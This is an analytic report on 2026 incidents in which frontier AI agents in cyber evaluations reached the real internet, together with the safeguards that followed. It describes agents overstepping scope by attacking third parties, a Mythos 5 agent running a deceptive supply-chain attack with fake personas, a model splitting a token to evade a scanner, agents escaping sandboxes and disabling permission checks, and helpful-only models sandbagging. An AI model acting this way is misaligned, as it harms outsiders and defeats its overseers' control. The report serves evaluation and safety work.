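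A proper scope in the prompt might therefore have prevented this incident, so leaving it out was an operational fault. But Opus 4.7 had inferred permission from a similar name and a working connection, and it almost never checked whether that was enough. It was able to recognise that it lacked permission, because when Anthropic asked who had authorised access to a real company's system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

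The false prompt seems a better excuse for Mythos 5, which at least claimed to believe it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the run.

Stronger evidence that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a direct statement that the host was on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

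Because of this work, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The revised account is more credible than the first because it rests on experiments and reflects worse on the company. However, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Its evidence from inside the models hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

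Anthropic had also made a training choice that probably weakened the main safeguard still in place. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The description "safety training on" was accurate for Mythos 5, but a test partner could learn little from it about how much that training would restrain the model.

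The January incident comes closest to a purely operational failure, at least at the start. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, understood that the task was impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information without questioning whether it was allowed to.

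A closed network would probably have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes, but it would also have left the models' behaviour undiscovered until some other barrier failed. The behaviour does not depend on an accidental connection, because Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in tests where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left the internet on. It also occurs outside cyber work. In simulated software and data tasks that could not be completed inside a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs.

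Anthropic considers misbehaviour this serious unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, is consistent with that view but describes similar, milder misbehaviour. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

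### What the missing safeguards would have caught

Anthropic ran its production classifiers over the transcripts of the three July incidents and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, so they would have stopped the legitimate test as well. An operator who wants to run a cyber evaluation therefore cannot leave them on.

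Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming tool, uses a classifier to block dangerous actions while letting the model carry on. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects this is because the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow.

A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model wrote down, in its reasoning, the harm it had identified. Operators would therefore benefit from running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and from giving it a description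 of the environment that does not come from the model.

### What to tell a model about missing safeguards

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse. This is true of an ordinary product, which also has classifiers and account checks, and it is useful because a model that acted as if it were the only safeguard would refuse many harmless requests. In these evaluations the statement was close to false, because the classifiers, the live monitoring and the closed network were all missing, which left little except the model's own judgement.

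This does not show that the statement caused the incidents. Anthropic reports no case in which a model excused an action by assuming that something else would stop it. The statement also concerns misuse, where a person wants harmful help, but in these incidents nobody was trying to misuse Claude, and the model itself chose the wrong targets. Other safeguards may justify giving a user the benefit of the doubt, but they do not justify a model being less careful about its own actions.

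One argument for telling a model which safeguards are off is that a model which relies on outside checks ought to know when they are gone. But the information can influence the model in unwanted ways, as it did when OpenAI told Astra about a monitor. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% against 13%). A model inclined to misbehave could also see the missing safeguards as opportunities. Anthropic's experiments varied the evidence about the environment, the permission to act and the means of stopping. They did not test what happens when a model learns that its classifiers are off, so the argument for telling it is untested.

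There is better evidence for telling the model its scope. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. This fell to 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. In a run of many hours, an operator should probably repeat the scope at intervals, especially before actions that affect other systems. Stating the scope at the start might work better than these figures suggest, since it could keep the model from starting in the wrong direction, but the replays began later and so didn't test this.

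Since August, Anthropic has asked test partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives a model that trusts it a reason to treat everything it finds online as fake. An operator could also tell the model to stop and report if it discovers that it can reach the internet.

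Calling the environment a simulation carries a similar risk. In every harmful run of Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model had treated something about the situation as fake. It was correct, but the models in the real incidents had reasoned in much the same way. Anthropic thinks that training in so many artificial environments may make its models more likely to conclude this when they are unsure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier recent models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

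Finally, the model needs a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In replays that started when its target disappeared, the model stopped within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. The January incident shows that the operator also has to test the stop command.

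### The new terms for test partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed under new rules by 31 August. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules, and says it follows them itself.

By default, the test environment may connect only to the interface through which the model runs. Before every evaluation, partners should verify this, which addresses the fault behind all four incidents. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected, and confirm that each task is solvable. Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. During the run, a monitor given this scope should watch the model's reasoning,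 actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, although it already knew about the incidents when it tested the monitors. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

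These rules let the two companies check much of what they had previously assumed. They would be stronger if a named person at each company confirmed the settings, since even with a checklist, each company might think the other had completed it. The rules also don't mention a working stop command for the model, although Anthropic's own experiments, published nine days later, support including one.

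### METR's investigation

In September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. On 5 November METR released a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*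 describes the study as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR appears not to have published its findings on the incidents by that date. The detailed evidence about the incidents, including the evidence against Anthropic's first explanation, still comes from Anthropic.

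## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with open internet and classifiers off

In the same month, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used the internet to target real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet by accident. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

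### What AISI opened and what it kept closed

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The runs took place inside virtual machines that isolated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems.

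AISI turned off the classifiers for the usual reason, and it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It says that both choices are common practice in frontier evaluations, but that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

In a statement on outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) writes that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI intended everything outside those networks to be off limits, but the prompt did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

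The reports are less clear about what "classifiers off" changed for each model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without their developers' classifiers. In its count of incidents, however, AISI writes "cyber classifiers disabled" only beside Sol. Anthropic already supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners without cyber safeguards, so AISI may have had little to switch off for that model. A test record should therefore name the classifiers each model started with as well as the ones the testers removed.

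The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them. But they protected AISI, and nothing comparable protected outsiders on the internet. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had open internet access and the classifiers were off. Restricting internet access or keeping the classifiers on would have left a technical barrier between a model's bad decision and outsiders. Without either safeguard, outsiders depended on the model's training and their own caution.

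### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Sol's two actions both came from one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would occur by chance only about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Sol's first action involved a GitHub access token that another developer's agent, almost certainly Mythos 5, had left in public.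 Sol's second action, making a server with attack code reachable from the internet, did not depend on the token.

The number of actions is an even weaker basis for comparison than the number of runs. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort.

The task also differed between runs, because in some of them a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going out of scope. AISI's post does not give how many such runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had more of them than Sol, the misconfigured prompt accounts for part of the gap.

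The other five models stayed in scope in every run, but this is weak evidence too, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that left its scope in one run out of ten would still have about a 39% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for software related to the theme of the exercise. It found a small public project outside the test, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and tried to get malicious code accepted into it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. A timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, covers more than 34 hours.

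A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used one of its invented personas to vouch for the code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the agent's actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

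### The causes AISI gives

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards methods their operators did not intend. The misconfigured prompts would have added to this, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI's later study suggests how a hard task can lead a model to attack a stranger's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real. In about a third of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, and in about a quarter, that its other routes looked blocked. It concluded that the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that attacking the project was an intended route. A prompt that wrongly implies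 there is no legitimate solution probably makes this mistake easier to make.

AISI had also not instructed the agents to leave real people alone, which it says had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The omission left some ambiguity. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the technical report's point that the agents had been asked to practise attackers' methods, and that manipulating people is a recognised one.

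Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have changed the model's behavior. During a long run, the software periodically replaces the record of the model's earlier work with a summary, so that it fits within what the model can read at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four of these pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

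An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples. This fits Anthropic's replays, in which a direct statement about permission changed a model's behaviour more than evidence that the target was real. But a 12% failure rate is too high to rely on an instruction alone. The researchers tested the prohibition only inside the summary, and the rate might be lower if it were in the operator's own prompt, where a model would normally find its scope.

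The original summary had made the problem worse by using words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. After each summary, the agent would have read its own earlier guess as an established fact. The researchers had to remove these words before they could start their experiments. An operator could limit the problem by keeping the scope in a separate text that the model cannot rewrite, and showing it again whenever the model resumes.

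AISI's confidence in alignment training was misplaced for other models too. When the researchers replayed the incident with seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The researchers suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved differently partly because it more often recognised that somebody might be testing its alignment.

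Another weakness was that AISI had no monitor built to watch this evaluation as it ran. The alert on the morning of 28 July came from its general security monitoring, which detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using that network to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, it might not have set off the alert.

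Finally, AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had a recent reason to do so. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, four days before the runs began, describes an earlier cyber task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI responded by further securing its own systems, but this did not protect outsiders whom another agent might target.

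In the same study, every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and the more capable ones did not clearly do so more often. AISI argues that the consequences can still grow, because a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. On this argument, a new model needs a new risk judgement even if it cheats no more often than the last one.

According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the technical report also lists the disabled classifiers as a possible factor. Anthropic's check of its own incidents suggests that the classifiers might have prevented the attacks, but only by stopping the legitimate exercise as well.

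### Containment and the new rules

AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. They treated this as a security incident, halted the related tests and cut off their colleagues' access to the strongest models. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines concerned. This was slower than the 30 minutes OpenAI now aims for, but far faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. The quick response did not make up for the late detection, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

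AISI took longer to inform others. OpenAI learned on 3 August, six days after the alert, that its model was involved. The next day, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope with outside testers, how it assesses their requests for internet access or fewer safeguards, and when a test must stop. Its models had also attacked a real website from one of Irregular's misconfigured environments, which was a second reason for the review. Before publishing its account, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

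AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It is also adding checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. On 1 October AISI published an update on the changes it had made and the work remaining.

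Before the incident, AISI had released a sandboxing toolkit (August 2025) and a benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes (March 2026). In April it reported that an agent inside a sandbox on its research platform had identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to each evaluation's design. After the incident, it added that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

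The July agents could do harm without breaking out of the sandbox because its configuration included an open internet connection. The sandbox settings for such a test therefore need to cover what an agent may send out as well as what it may reach inside. If an agent needs only tools, it could download them from a list of approved sites or a local copy, with no ability to open accounts or contact people. This restriction makes the test less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet, but the testers can simulate some of what is missing.

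### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next test used a simulated internet, again with the classifiers off. On 28 September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe the method and give results for eight models. In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the model receives a cyber challenge with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and another AI model invents the results of its actions. The researchers then check how far the model goes towards attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% and Sol in 7%.

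AISI's ranking of Astra and Sol seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, while AISI deliberately put the models in a frustrating cyber challenge. One model may behave better than another in ordinary work but worse under that kind of pressure.

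Astra also often recognised that the environment was not real. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Astra might act differently on the real internet, so AISI's figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would attack a real project. The researchers still count the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. The attacks broke the rules of the task even in a simulation, and in July Mythos 5 had claimed that real people were simulated.

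The rate of attempts to deliver malicious code varies so much between related models that a judgement about one is a poor guide to the next. GPT-5.5 never tried, while Sol tried in 7% of runs and Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In July, AISI applied the same internet setting to seven models at once. An operator should instead decide the setting separately for each model before its first run, and record the date and the exact model version.

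A rate of 60% in a simulated test like AISI's is reason enough to keep a model off the internet, but a rate near zero does not show that access is safe. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and they may have behaved well for that reason.

GPT-5.5's result of zero has a different weakness. In its reasoning, the model gave up mainly because of practical obstacles, and less often because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Better tools or an easier target could change its behaviour even if the model stays the same, so an operator who changes either should make the judgement again.

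## Models without refusal training inside AI companies

The models in AISI's tests could still refuse requests, because AISI had switched off only the classifiers around them. Helpful-only models lack refusal training. Developers publish test scores for these models, but much less about how the models behave.

### What companies use them for

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes for AI safety researchers, mentions that, besides capability tests, helpful-only models can be used for training new models with different values, which a safety-trained model might resist.

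Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how a helpful-only model differs from a safety-trained model with its filters off. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser filters for vetted customers. Without the extra production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 still refused 90.3% of malicious programming requests. It also refused to take part in a test of influence campaigns, in which a model runs fake accounts on simulated social media for several weeks. A helpful-only version took part and scored 29.5 out of 32 when told to discourage voters and 28.5 when told to inflame social divisions. The helpful-only version of the earlier Mythos 5 had scored 24 and 23.5.

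Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with running such a campaign almost without human oversight. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the scores are close to the test's maximum and Claude simulated the people being manipulated.

The card describes both Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, although Mythos 5.1 refuses to run the campaign and the helpful-only version runs it. Testers should therefore record separately whether the refusal training and the filters were present.

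It can also be hard to tell which version produced a score. For Mythos 5.1, the experts who tried to draw out help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved during training. Several automated scores on known biological weapons also came from that snapshot, while the automated tests on novel weapons used the finished model. But the card reports the scores simply as those of Mythos 5.1, and its summary of the risk findings says the evaluations used the final snapshot. The score on one long virology task was 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, so a different version could have scored below 0.80. This made little practical difference because Anthropic already applies the protections meant for a model with that ability.

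Testing with the filters on can also give misleading results. The card says that external evaluations must now run with Anthropic's blocking classifiers enabled. This is presumably a default, since Anthropic still lets partners that meet its requirements test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. When a cyber classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. This was published as Fable 5.1's score, but it mostly reflects Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

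### What changes besides refusals

Developers have published little about their internal models without refusal training. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Experts also found that the model made overoptimistic plans, guessed at yields and doses, and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary model too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, the experts may have slightly underestimated how much the ordinary model could help someone who got past its refusals.

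The card's long alignment assessment covers the finished model except where noted, so it offers little guidance on how a helpful-only version would behave when employees use it.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that helpful-only GPT-4o, a much older model, had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training. The researchers attribute this to how they made the model helpful-only. Further training on some harmless datasets raised the score, in some cases to three times the original.

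*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines the question most directly, with tests of helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and two modified open models. The Sonnet 4 version sometimes expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. The Sonnet 4.5 version still often refused harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user later asked about it.

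Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. An operator therefore can't rely on an instruction to restore refusals. A list of permitted machines is a different kind of instruction and may work better, but the operator should test it before relying on it.

A helpful-only model's test scores may also understate its ability. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic tasks along with information that a high score would interfere with their assigned goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test. The set-up was artificial, and OpenAI's two versions of Astra scored similarly in biological design, but a developer should still check a helpful-only model's transcripts for deliberate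 failure before treating its score as the limit of its ability.

The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models by rewarding compliance with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not produce them, so the training against refusals is the likely cause. Adding training on a written description of how a helpful-only model should think and behave reduced most of the problems, but the models with the most training of this kind deliberately underperformed more often. When asked how they had been trained, these models often described themselves as ordinary safety-trained models. The deployment record is therefore a more reliable way for an operator to check which version is running than asking the model.

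These findings may not hold for the helpful-only models that companies use now. The Claude versions in the study are older, the researchers did not know how Anthropic had trained them, and misalignment varied greatly between models.

### Who may use them and what the company records

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the safeguards they require when many employees use a frontier model. Two companies said they give access to helpful-only models for a limited time, and only to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. One said it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeps them for at least 30 days.

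OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear answer. OpenAI pointed to its published framework, which calls for extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest capability level, and said it had no such model. Google DeepMind described its approach as "nuanced" and dependent on the product, the type of harm and the use. All the answers are companies' own descriptions of their rules, and they don't show how often a company turns down an application or whether permissions expire in practice.

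Time limits on access are sensible because employees change projects and companies often forget to withdraw their old access. But keeping logs for 30 days is a weak minimum. The first signs of trouble in OpenAI's training runs came 72 days before the alert that led it to halt the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of those signs by the time of the alert.

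*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a much longer gap at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so nothing reached a reviewer.

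Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The models those contractors used still had refusal training and lacked only filters. The same fault would be more serious with a helpful-only model, where the log may be one of the few safeguards left. The switch that removes a filter should not be able to stop logging.

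Access rules also depend on controlling the credentials. On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

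### How OpenAI withdrew and restored a long-running model

Models that aren't helpful-only can also need tighter rules inside a company. OpenAI gave employees only limited, monitored access to the long-running, general-purpose model that it withdrew and later restored in 2026. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

In one internal OpenAI evaluation, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it instead followed the challenge's own instructions to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts.

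In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A check that looks at each action separately could easily miss the plan, because neither piece looks like a token.

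OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests. It had also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better. A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

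OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. In the 20 July post, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The results support a limited return, but the severity ratings look too lenient. In one missed action, the model connected to the user's other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Ratings based on what the model tried to do would probably have been higher. OpenAI does not say how many actions were caught or missed, and it notes that the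 model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay.

The monitor also lets the user decide whether to resume, and the user may be impatient to finish the task. This is reasonable for a false alarm in ordinary work, but if the model has tried to leave its sandbox, somebody outside the project should decide.

Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in internal use. It reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers and, very rarely, started helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and in them the model was pursuing the user's task rather than a goal of its own.

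### Risk reports on internal use

A system card usually comes out when a company releases a model, by which time employees may have used it for months. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose an earlier report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Developers would write one whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the deployment is safe.

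The report would describe the safeguards, the risks that remain despite them, and measurable indicators for each combination of a threat and a factor that makes it worse. Indicators for the insider threat would go mainly to regulators in confidence, to avoid helping the insiders. The report's single format is meant to serve the laws and codes of California, New York and the European Union. To limit the work, a developer could generally report only on its most capable or highest-risk internal model.

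A helpful-only version may be no more capable than the finished model, but it could still require a report because it is riskier, provided the developer counts it as a separate model. If the developer treats it as a test copy of a model it has already assessed, the report might never mention who can use the helpful-only version.

Anthropic already publishes something similar. Its February 2026 risk report said it expected to issue such reports every three to six months, covering its safeguards as well as its models. The August report also covers a model that employees use but that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios, so a system card tied to a release would not have covered it. But with a fixed schedule, a model could be in internal use for months before the next report, so Maheshwari and colleagues' trigger is better for new deployments.

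A report can also miss risks that its authors did not think to examine. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms, which were running without biological classifiers when it was published. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also discloses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

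Outside reviewers can find such gaps only if they see more than the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of the February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to look for omissions. The Next Web reports that the model flagged one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and criticized Anthropic's complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

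## Vetted customers who get models that refuse less

Customers can also get models with fewer safeguards. In a trusted-access programme, a developer checks who a customer is and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for that customer only. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for cybersecurity, reasonably assuming that a vetted security team is less likely to misuse an exploit than an anonymous user. But the incidents of July 2026 involved no malicious user, and vetting a customer does not help keep a model within its scope.

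### How OpenAI's Daybreak works

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they work in cyber defence. At first the programme was partly a remedy for false alarms, because users whose accounts OpenAI's monitors had restricted to the weaker GPT-5.2 could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining.

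In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red also covers exploit development and penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI had offered both tiers to individuals, but by late November it accepted only organisations for Red, with some exceptions. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. They then verify their identity, and OpenAI reviews the application, considering the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to improve security more widely. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe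 their security work and what they want the model for. Passing an identity check or having a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

After a customer is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and in Codex the user then has to switch it on. When programs called OpenAI's models directly, requests that didn't specify a mode used to run at the highest tier available, so enabling Daybreak for a project could change the mode of programs that nobody had edited. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, requests that don't specify a mode get standard safeguards. This default is safer, and it also helps with record-keeping because a relaxed request has to name its tier.

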